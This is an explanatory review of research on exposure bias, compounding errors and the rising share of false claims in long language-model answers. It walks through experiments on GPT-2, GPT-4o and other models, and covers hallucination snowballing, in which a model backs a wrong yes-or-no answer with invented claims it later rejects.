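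prediction ratio = D(self-written prefixes) / D(real prefixes)

D is the average distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for human writing, so He and colleagues treated a 16-layer network's probabilities as correct. They then trained a 4-layer network on text generated by the larger one and measured how much the two networks' predictions differed.

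In both cases, a ratio above 1 means the model does worse after its own text. For comparison, they also tested real prefixes with the words in random order.

| Ratio | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (BLEU), self-written prefix | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Prediction, self-written prefix | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Quality (BLEU), shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
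| Prediction, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

BLEU is not very sensitive here, since even a shuffled prefix changed the quality ratio by only 6 to 11%. The prediction ratio is more informative, because shuffling the prefix nearly doubled the prediction error. The model's own text raised that error by 1 to 3%, and the effect did not grow with length. Of the five quality and variety scores, only one, a measure of variety, had a ratio that rose steadily with length, from 1.002 to 1.010.

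The BLEU scores behind these ratios show why the comparison needs real prefixes. Between 20 and 60 words, the score fell from 0.392 to 0.375 after self-written prefixes and from 0.392 to 0.376 after real ones. Because the two drops are nearly equal, the drop after self-written prefixes doesn't by itself show that errors were compounding.

Human judges gave similar results. He and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate the continuations from 0 to 5, with five ratings for each of 250 passages per condition. The workers rated quality before they saw the prefix. With 20-word prefixes, average quality was 3.74 after real text and 3.72 after the model's own text. With 60-word prefixes, the averages were 3.61 and 3.59. These differences could easily be due to chance, since their uncertainty was about 0.08. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its prefix differed slightly more, by 0.11 to 0.13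 points, but this gap did not grow steadily with length either. The model's own prefixes were also less coherent, which made them harder to continue sensibly and biased the comparison against them.

#### When the ratio would be large

He and colleagues built a small example of a model that would fail their test. Suppose every text has two words, each either A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. A badly trained model starts with A 90% of the time. After A it writes A again 90% of the time, so its probabilities are off by 0.4, but after B its probabilities are correct. Half of all real texts start with A, so the average error on real prefixes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. On the model's own prefixes it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which gives a prediction ratio of 1.8.

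Errors are therefore worse on self-written text if a model most often writes the prefixes it handles worst. He et al. argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because the model gets more practice at continuing prefixes that are common in the training text and also writes those prefixes more often.

They also tested ScratchGAN, which is trained without teacher forcing to produce text that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Its prediction ratio was mostly below 1, meaning it did better after its own text than after real text. This suggests that the ratio depends on the training method. But ScratchGAN still produced worse text overall than models trained with teacher forcing, so removing exposure bias was not enough to produce better text.

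### Recovery from damaged prefixes

The model could also return to ordinary writing after a damaged prefix, an ability that He and colleagues call self-recovery. In one example, they shuffled the words of an article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer. The prefix ended with "( Air Marshal against West April July", but the model then wrote grammatical sentences about a wing commander who replaced Headlam in 1942.

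Researchers damaged prefixes by either shuffling the words or replacing 30% of them with random ones. To measure recovery, they let the model write for a while after the damaged prefix before scoring its text. Replacing 30% of the words initially lowered the quality score by about 10%. With both kinds of damage, the harm shrank as the model wrote more words, whereas it should have grown if errors led to more errors.

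A small test with a German–English translation system gave similar results. The system normally translated the German for "as soon as the judge saw me" correctly. When He and colleagues forced the translation to begin with the random words "still take open", the system continued with "action as the judge saw me". It was soon following the German sentence again, although it couldn't remove the bad opening. They tested only short sentences and caution that exposure bias could still be serious in translation.

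He and colleagues suggest that self-recovery counteracts the mismatch between training and use. But a model can recover in this sense, by writing normal sentences again, without detecting or correcting a false statement.

### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write completions of up to 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 finetuned on Wikipedia, which they called the oracle, as a stand-in for the truth. They defined the error at each position as the KL divergence between the oracle's predictions and the model's after the same prefix.

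Let R(l) be the total error over the first l tokens when the model continues its own text, and ε(l) the average error per token when it continues real text. They then defined two measures:

accumulated error = R(l) / ε(l)

excess error = 100% × (R(l) − l × ε(l)) / (l × ε(l))

Suppose a model's average error on real text is 0.5 per token. If it does equally well on its own text, its total error over 100 tokens is 50. The accumulated error is then 50 / 0.5 = 100, and the excess error is zero. If the total is 70 instead, the accumulated error is 70 / 0.5 = 140, and the excess error is 40%.

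Arora and colleagues reported that accumulated error grew "near-quadratically" with length and took this as confirmation of the theoretical bound from imitation learning. However, the effect was much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. For GPT-2 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, they reported an excess error of 61%, so the total was about 1.6 times what it would have been without compounding. In the worst case under the bound, the total for a text of 512 tokens would be 512 times as large.

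The results support compounding, but the growth was also much slower than quadratic. Excess error rose roughly linearly with length. If it reached 61% at 512 tokens, the total error would be about 2.5 times the total at 256 tokens, compared with 2 times without compounding and 4 times with quadratic growth.

### The effect of how tokens are picked

The excess error varied greatly with the decoding method, the rule by which the software picks each token:

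| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search: keep the five most probable partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy: always take the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Sample from the top tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Sample from all tokens (temperature 1) | 39% | 19% |
| Sample from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
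| Sample from all tokens with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |

Only about 3% of four-token sequences in human text were repeats. Greedy decoding repeatedly produced text such as "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans".

All six rows are for the same model with the same weights, but the excess error ranged from 25% to 70%, so the decoding method must be at least part of the cause. Arora and colleagues conclude that the differences must reflect exposure bias because they can't come from training. But exposure bias is itself a claim about training, which was the same in every row.

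Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, can produce unnatural text even from a perfect model. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Sampling from this model gives realistic sequences, but greedy decoding gives heads every time. The model's probabilities are already correct, so training it on its own output wouldn't improve them. In language, greedy decoding similarly leads to prefixes that hardly ever occur in human writing, and an imperfect model then has to continue them.

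A supporter of the exposure bias theory can reasonably reply that a model trained to continue such prefixes might escape from them, so training and decoding can cause the damage together. But results from greedy decoding and beam search can't show how much harm teacher forcing does on its own. Sampling at temperature 1 is the fairer test because it uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged.

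#### Why loops don't settle the cause

*Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) examined what happens before GPT-2 gets caught in a loop. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 looped in 93% of cases. Chiang and Chen compared 50 pairs of real and generated passages, using only the generated text from before the loop. They correctly identified the generated passage in 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and in 92% when they included the first pass through the repeated text.

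Chiang and Chen also found that after GPT-2 read its own text, its internal values moved into regions that real text rarely produced. Exposure bias predicts both unnatural text and unfamiliar internal states, and they conclude that it probably causes part of the problem. However, they did not test whether replacing the unnatural text would stop the loop. Each passage also began with 50 tokens of real text, so loops developed even when GPT-2 started from entirely human writing.

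### Why the two studies disagree

He and colleagues mainly sampled from all tokens, so their results are best compared with the 39% excess error under sampling, not the larger figures for greedy decoding or beam search. When they sampled from only the 40 most probable words, the quality ratios were again about 1.01 or less.

Length explains some of the remaining difference, since the prefixes in He and colleagues' tests were no longer than 100 words. If the 39% excess error built up steadily over 512 tokens, GPT-2's error at the hundredth token would already have been about 15% above its level on real text. The increase that He and colleagues found at that length was about 1%, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

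The two groups also measured distance differently. Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no upper limit. If the oracle is certain of the next token, the divergence is 6.9 when the model gives that token a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 when it gives one in a million. He and colleagues used a distance with an upper limit, and both cases would be close to it. A few very bad predictions can therefore greatly increase Arora and colleagues' total while hardly changing the prediction ratio.

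The reference model is a more serious problem. In He and colleagues' artificial setting, the 16-layer network generated the smaller network's training text, so its predictions are correct by definition, even after strange prefixes. Arora and colleagues' oracle only estimated how Wikipedia articles continue. Finetuning on Wikipedia had not trained it to continue GPT-2's incoherent text, so some of the excess error may come from the oracle itself.

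An oracle from the same family may also share the model's faults. Chiang and Chen did not use next-token predictors to score GPT-2's text, because such models might give overly high scores to text from a similar model. If GPT-2 and its oracle both assign high probability to a loop continuing, the measured error is small even though the text is bad. This may be why greedy decoding had a lower excess error than beam search despite producing more repetition.

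The setup used by He and colleagues also has weaknesses. Their smaller network learned from text written by another network, which may be easier to imitate than human writing. They also point out that a model that ignored the prefix would pass their test, however badly it wrote. Their results are good evidence that self-written text did little extra harm to these small models over 100 words, but much weaker evidence about harm that develops over several pages.

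### Measurements of longer text and larger models

A different measurement suggests that sampled text does slowly move away from human writing. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word. On real text, GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words, and this rose to 61.2 on text it had written itself. The three other models tested also became more uncertain on their own text.

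Generated text can become less like human writing as it grows longer, even if the prediction ratio is close to 1. It is hard for anyone to predict what follows a strange sentence, so a good model should become less certain after one. Each prediction may still be as accurate as before, given the text so far. In that case small errors are adding up in the prefix, but the error rate isn't necessarily rising.

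Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made the same kind of measurement on much larger models, including Llama 3 with up to 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. They gave pretrained models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a computer program and had them continue, limiting each sample to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the models generated more text. Length alone can't explain the rise, because the models' loss on human text stayed about the same or fell slightly at later positions.

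For prose, the gap between entropy and loss shrank slowly as models got larger. Across the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, it was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.13. At that rate, a model 100 times larger still has 55% of the gap. For code, the power was about −0.35, so a model 100 times larger has only 20% of the gap.

#### Rare words as a possible cause

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how generated text goes wrong. Human language contains many rare words and ideas, and a language model has to give each of them some probability. When it writes one that it saw only once in training, it may not continue well. Kalai and colleagues also count things that occur once in their argument about birthdays, but Cao and colleagues are concerned with what happens after the model writes them.

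If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing an item seen only once shrinks with the number of training examples m as

m^(1/α − 1)

Cao and colleagues estimated α at about 1.5 for code, which gives a power of −1/3, so a thousand times more data cuts the risk to a tenth. For stories, α was about 1.1, so the same increase only halves the risk. For Wikipedia text, α was slightly below 1, so the formula predicts no improvement. The measured trends were fairly close to these predictions, but three sets of text are too few to establish the explanation.

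#### Why chatbots can still write long answers

Two common adjustments counteract the rise in entropy. Lowering the temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more likely, and training a model to follow instructions has a similar effect. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the largest instruction-trained models had too little entropy instead of too much. These adjustments also reduce variety and raise the loss on human text. People mostly use instruction-trained models, so Cao and colleagues' measurements of pretrained models are a poor guide to how much a chatbot's writing deteriorates.

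Cao and colleagues found too much entropy at temperature 1 and reduced it by lowering the temperature. Their recommendation to lower it also conflicts with the results of Arora and colleagues, who found the least excess error at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. One possible reason is that GPT-2 and its oracle make similarly vague predictions after very random text, which would keep their measured disagreement small however bad the text is.

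Nobody appears to have repeated the prefix-switching experiment or the excess-error measurement on a large general-purpose language model from 2024–2026. Cao and colleagues came closest, but they did not switch prefixes or measure errors against a reference model. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* used a measure much like Arora and colleagues' on 1,000 responses longer than 100 tokens, but only for a small image-and-text model. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) cite Arora and colleagues on the harm from exposure bias, but the models they train have only 120 million to 1.1 billion weights and imitate models with 1.5 or 7 billion. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, but its tasks are scored for correctness, not text quality.

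### Good writing that contains false facts

None of the scores in these experiments would reliably detect a factual error. Changing Karin Lindqvist's birth year from 1931 to 1934 leaves almost every word sequence in her biography intact, so BLEU would hardly change. Entropy measures how certain a model is, and repetition scores count repeated tokens. The crowdworkers in the study by He et al. rated whether text was grammatical, informative and logical, but nobody asked them to check the facts.

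The sample texts show that high-quality text can still be false. Arora and colleagues judged that sampling at temperature 1.2 gave the most coherent text, but their example places Fort Hood near "Fort Laramie, Mississippi". Fort Hood is in Texas and Fort Laramie is in Wyoming. The text from greedy decoding mostly repeated a single claim about a blockade, while the temperature 1.2 text made a new claim in almost every sentence.

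He and colleagues also had their model write about "Angel of Death", a song from Slayer's 1986 album *Reign in Blood*. In the prefix it wrote itself, the model placed the song on a 2004 album called *Blood Rush*. It went on to write, in ordinary English, that the song came out as a single in Europe in June 2005 and reached number 16 in the UK.

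## Why longer answers contain a larger share of false facts

Researchers measure how many false facts an answer contains by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one. In long answers, the share of false claims usually rises as the answer goes on. Exposure bias predicts this rise, but so does a simpler explanation, that a model first states the facts it learned best and then moves on to ones it learned less well. Experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, favour the simpler explanation, although some results from other models don't fit it.

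### Errors by position

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into short claims, about 26 to 41 on average, and checked them against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. This share was significantly lower in the later parts of the biographies for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that this is because biographies begin with details such as nationality and profession, which appear more often in the training text, and because early errors may lead to later ones.

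Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, found the same decline in GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In two Mistral models, precision hardly changed with position, but the number of false claims still rose towards the end. The later parts must therefore have contained more claims in total, so errors accumulated at a steady rate per claim rather than compounding.

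*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) measures how sharply true claims give way to false ones in model-written biographies. The researchers split each biography at every possible point, averaged the share of true claims before the split and the share of false claims after it, and took the highest average as the biography's score. For example, if eight claims are true, true, true, true, false, false, true and false, the best split comes after the fourth, and the score is (1 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.88. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78. Even claims in random order can score well above 0.5, because the score uses the best split. But more than 40% of Llama 2's biographies showed a statistically significant separation when compared with shuffled versions.

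In 37% of the biographies, the best cut came within the first tenth of the claims. For example, Llama 2 stated one correct fact about the athlete Steve Cummins and then invented a career for him. The first error may have caused the later ones, or the model may have known only one fact about Cummins.

### The effect of length in GPT-4o

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested three explanations for the decline in accuracy: earlier errors cause later ones, a long prefix makes the task harder, or the model runs out of well-known facts, which they call facts exhaustion.

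They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, each with a requested length of 100 to 500 words. Their automatic checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search for any claim the page didn't support. If the search didn't support the claim either, they counted it as an error. On a sample of 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

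Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small compared with the gap between biographies of well-known and obscure people. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure.

A rough calculation shows where the extra errors occur. If a 500-word biography were a 100-word biography with 400 words added, and claims were spread evenly through it, precision would be 94.5% in the first 100 words, 89.9% in the next 100 and 89.4% in the last 300. The error rate would nearly double after the first 100 words and then stay almost level, whereas compounding should make it keep rising. This is only an approximation, because real long answers are not just short ones with text added.

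The checker's mistakes may also explain some of the decline. Its verdicts differed from people's on about 11% of the sample, more than the 5 to 10% of claims it counted as errors in GPT-4o's biographies. A true claim about an obscure detail is harder to confirm with one Wikipedia page and one search. If longer answers contain more such details, the checker will wrongly count more of their claims as false.

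### Testing whether errors spread

Zhao and colleagues first looked at whether errors occur close together. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros for supported claims and ones for unsupported claims, and calculated how closely each value was related to the value k claims later:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for claim t, and x̄ is the average for that biography. Neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and claims further apart had no significant correlation.

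Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors in consecutive claims can mean a large change in risk. If 10% of claims are false overall, a claim is false about 19% of the time after a false claim and 9% of the time after a true one. Yet even if the earlier error caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall error rate only from 9% to 10%. The increase would also level off within a few claims, so it couldn't produce a decline in accuracy over hundreds of words.

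Part of the correlation probably does not come from one error causing another. If a biography says that Karin Lindqvist won the Wallmark Medal in 1972, a checker may split this into one claim about the medal and another about the year. If she never won it, both claims are false, although the model made only one mistake. On the other hand, the formula subtracts each biography's average, which could remove most of the effect of an early error that made the rest of the answer worse.

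#### Falsifying the first sentence

To look for such an effect, Zhao et al. changed the opening of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from it. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. He et al. had earlier switched prefixes in a similar way to measure text quality, but Zhao et al. measured factual precision.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
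|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The falsified sentences still had a precision of 83% because most of the claims in them remained true. The second sentence became slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance, and the later text as a whole became slightly more accurate. GPT-4o wrote a little less after a falsified opening, averaging 58.6 claims after the first sentence instead of 60.4. If it left out claims that were likely to be false, this could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

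The result is good evidence that one wrong detail doesn't cause errors throughout a biography. It is weaker evidence about serious mistakes, because getting a birth date wrong by a year and a day affects little else in the biography. If the opening had called Ford a surgeon, GPT-4o would have had to contradict it or invent a medical career. The inserted errors also replaced facts that GPT-4o had mostly stated correctly, whereas a model's own errors are more likely to occur where its knowledge is poor. Replacing a model's own first error with the truth would directly test the effect of such errors.

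### Testing a long prefix

A long prefix might reduce accuracy even if everything in it is true. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied in length. The second was always about 200 words on the person's career, and they fact-checked only that section.

Precision in the career section barely changed with the length of the text before it. It went from 92.5% to 92.3% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.5% to 92.8% when the personal-life section came first and grew from about 150 to 450 words.

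This experiment is also evidence against compounding, perhaps better evidence than the falsified sentences, because GPT-4o made the errors itself. Longer sections on a person's early life almost certainly contained more false claims, yet the career sections that followed them were no less accurate. The change of subject may explain this, however, since a false claim about someone's school has little bearing on the films they later made.

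### Running out of well-known facts

If facts exhaustion is correct, precision should depend on how much the model has to write about each topic. Zhao and colleagues compared biographies of about 400 words on one topic with biographies of the same length split equally between two topics. They combined the results so that each topic contributed the same number of words in both conditions.

Splitting the length between two topics raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. If the first 200 words on a topic are equally accurate in both conditions, precision in the second 200 words of a single-topic answer must be about 84% for the first pair and 80% for the second, which is 4 to 6 points lower than in the first 200.

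Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. The experiment supports this, but its result would be the same if errors affected only later claims on the same topic. For example, a false claim about a person's childhood might lead to more false claims about that childhood but leave the career section unaffected. The falsified first sentences are evidence against this possibility, but a wrong birth date is a weak test of it.

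They also give an example that fits their conclusion poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. They count this as one of the speculative details that a longer answer adds. But the 100-word version had already dated the appointment to February 2010, so the error looks more like a failure of recall than the result of running out of facts.

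#### Do models know less about their later claims?

Facts exhaustion concerns what the model knows, but Zhao and colleagues measured only whether its claims were true. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) comes closer to measuring knowledge. It tested seven open models with up to 72 billion weights, partly by asking each model whether the claims in its own answers were true. The models were less confident about claims from later in the answers. In one version of the test, the model was given each claim alone, so earlier errors could not have influenced its judgement. This fits facts exhaustion well. However, another measure of confidence, based on how often a claim reappeared when the model answered again, was lowest in the middle of the answer.

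Tu and colleagues had similarly mixed results. They turned ChatGPT's claims into questions with answers and asked it whether each answer was right. When they added the option "None of the above", ChatGPT rejected some true claims it had previously accepted, more often when the claims came from later in the text. Several stronger models, however, judged their own claims about equally well wherever the claims appeared in the text.

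An experiment on models that describe images also fits facts exhaustion. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that false details appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, and when the prompt already contained two sentences describing the image and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with fewer obvious things to mention.

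### When the model can't choose its facts

If accuracy declines because a model writes its best-known facts first, the decline should disappear when someone else chooses the facts and their order. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on 600 subjects, using prompts that each asked for five specific facts about one subject. Accuracy still fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

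The later questions may have been harder, since another language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles, which tend to begin with the main facts. The results give this some support. Most models answered only 30 to 50% of the questions correctly when asked each one separately, so an accuracy of 51.3% on the first questions suggests that those were easier than average.

Difficulty can't explain everything. For about a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and it was usually right when asked about the fact separately. In those cases, the model had the fact but failed to produce it in the longer answer. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder.

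They also found that accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and they describe this as errors building on each other. But a model that knows little about a subject will also give several wrong answers in a row.

Supplying the facts doesn't remove the decline either. Tu and colleagues found that giving models relevant documents raised precision overall, but later parts of the answers were still less accurate than earlier ones. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that 800-word summaries of long documents became less faithful to their sources towards the end. The model had the whole document in its prompt, so a lack of stored facts can't explain this decline. Some other effect of length or position must contribute, at least in summaries.

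### The case that errors spread more in larger models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhao and colleagues. It covers 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights and reports that the error rate rises more steeply within an answer as models get larger. It expresses this rise as a percentage of the error rate at the start. Converting the figures for three Qwen3 models back into error rates gives a different impression:

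| Model | Biographies, start | Biographies, end | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 63.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 92.2% | 26.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 45.5% | 11.1% | 28.1% |

The largest model is the most accurate at both the start and the end of the answer. The smallest gets almost everything in a biography wrong from the start, so its error rate can hardly rise. On LongFact++, a benchmark of long answers on other subjects, the error rate rises by fewer percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. Facts exhaustion can also explain a steep rise in a large model, which recalls the main facts about a person well and the minor ones poorly.

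Neighbouring claims provide more direct evidence. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The analysis included only answers with both true and false claims, to control for difficult subjects, but this control is too weak because those answers can still have different error rates. If half of the answers have an error rate of 20% and half have 60%, and errors within each answer are independent, a claim is false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% after a true one. The ratio is then 1.5, although no error has caused another. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each biography's average.

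The study also tested an intervention in which a second, stronger model scored the possible next tokens while the first model wrote. Where the two models' predictions differed greatly, the software made the first model less likely to choose the tokens with unusually large differences. This removed 35 to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. Applying it only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60% of second errors. But the scores add information from the stronger model, which could improve the later claims even if the earlier error did no harm. The intervention never replaced the false claim, so it can't show how much harm that claim caused.

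The evidence that errors spread is better for tasks that need no stored facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, models converted a long DNA sequence by a fixed rule, and inserting errors into the earlier output made later output less accurate. Errors can also spread when each step uses the results of the one before. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined AI systems that search the web and write reports, and traced later errors to earlier false claims. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. But early errors have more later steps to affect, so they would make up more than a third of such errors even if every error were equally likely to affect each later step.

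## Does one false statement cause the next?

In 2023, GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is a prime number and answered that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used the term snowballing for cases where a model supports a false answer with false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately. They thought exposure bias was the likely cause. Their experiments are good evidence that a false answer leads to other false claims. They are much weaker evidence about the role of exposure bias, because it can't explain the first error and may not be needed to explain the later ones.

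### False claims in support of a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In each set, a model could defend a wrong answer only with a claim that is easy to check:

- Prime numbers: is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? The answer was always yes, so a model that answers no has to invent factors.
- Senators: did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no, so a model that answers yes has to make a false claim about a senator.
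- Flights: given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was always no, so a model that answers yes has to invent a connection.

When ChatGPT or GPT-4 answered wrongly, the researchers took the false supporting claim and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it rejected |
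|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

Based on the paper's counts, ChatGPT's rejection rate on senators is 64% rather than 69%, which would lower its average to 66%. In a later version, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94% of its false claims.

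Both halves of the test have a weakness. Since every question in a set has the same correct answer, the error rates partly reflect whether a model tends to begin with "Yes" or "No". The correct reply to the follow-up questions was usually no, so a model that always answered no would seem to recognise all its mistakes. But some replies do show knowledge. For example, GPT-4 had claimed that Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, but correctly named Bowdoin College when asked separately.

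The wrong answer clearly does cause the false claim here. An answer of "Yes" would not have required any factors of 9677. But no true factorisation can support the answer "No", so GPT-4 could only invent one, leave the answer unexplained or take it back. The invented factors depend on the wrong answer, just as Karin Lindqvist's age depends on the wrong birth year. Snowballing is therefore weak evidence that one error makes unrelated errors, such as a false claim about Lindqvist's medal, more likely.

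### What caused the first error

ChatGPT began 98.4% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 95.7% that way. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how people write, often giving the answer before the explanation. But a person has usually worked out the answer before writing it, whereas these models had to produce it in a single step.

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if widely held conjectures are true, this is too little to solve problems such as finding a route through a large enough network. The result doesn't show whether 12 flights make a large enough network, and the senator questions require a search through many people rather than a long calculation. But in all three sets of questions, the model had to answer before it could write down any intermediate steps.

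The prefix at that moment was a question that the researchers had written, so exposure bias can't explain the wrong answer.

When Zhang et al. (2024) added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, even though the models now wrote several sentences first and so answered from more of their own text. Snowballing still occurred, as 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Zhang et al. also reported that snowballing persisted with more random sampling and with beam search.

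Extra computation can make a model's answers more accurate even if the text it writes is useless. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without thinking first. They replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on 1,000 SimpleQA questions was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. On a second set, EntityQuestions, it was 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered immediately, but the right year after the filler.

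Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA, performance fell once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens. But a moderate amount made the model more accurate, even though a short sentence repeated many times is very unlike human writing. An unfamiliar prefix therefore doesn't always cause errors, and the benefit of extra computation can outweigh any harm.

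### Replacing the first wrong fact

An experimenter can test whether one error causes others by changing the first one and seeing what the model writes next. When Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the later text stayed as accurate as before. In a 2026 preprint, *From Architecture to Output*, three researchers at Metropolitan University in Bangladesh tried the opposite and replaced a model's first wrong fact with the true one.

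They asked three models 200 SimpleQA questions and kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim based on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and had the model continue. In a second version, they inserted a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again in a new conversation.

With the true fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later false or unsupported claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75, although the continuations were about as long as before. The different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, which weakens the evidence that the first error caused many of the others. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the true fact and 39% after the other wrong one. The difference could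 easily be chance, but a rough calculation from these results makes it unlikely that the true fact was better by more than about 5 percentage points.

The researchers offer two explanations. Any replacement might interrupt a chain of claims that depended on the original wrong fact, or the later errors might have been separate inventions that the model happened not to repeat. The second explanation is made more plausible by the researchers' choice of answers that contained unsupported claims, since such answers will tend to contain fewer when a model writes them again. Similarly, if someone picks 100 coins that have just landed heads and tosses them again, only about 50 will land heads, whatever happens between the tosses. To measure this effect, the researchers would have had to keep the original wrong fact and have the model write several new continuations.

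When asked again in a new conversation, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly. So the model usually made the first error by guessing when it lacked the correct answer or couldn't retrieve it, not by suppressing a correct answer to stay consistent.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because the two studies asked the models about different claims. Zhang and colleagues asked about the supporting claims, such as whether 13 divides 9677, which a model can check with a short calculation or a well-known fact. The Bangladeshi researchers asked about the main answer, which was an obscure fact. They never asked about the later claims separately, so their results can't show whether those claims were snowballing in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

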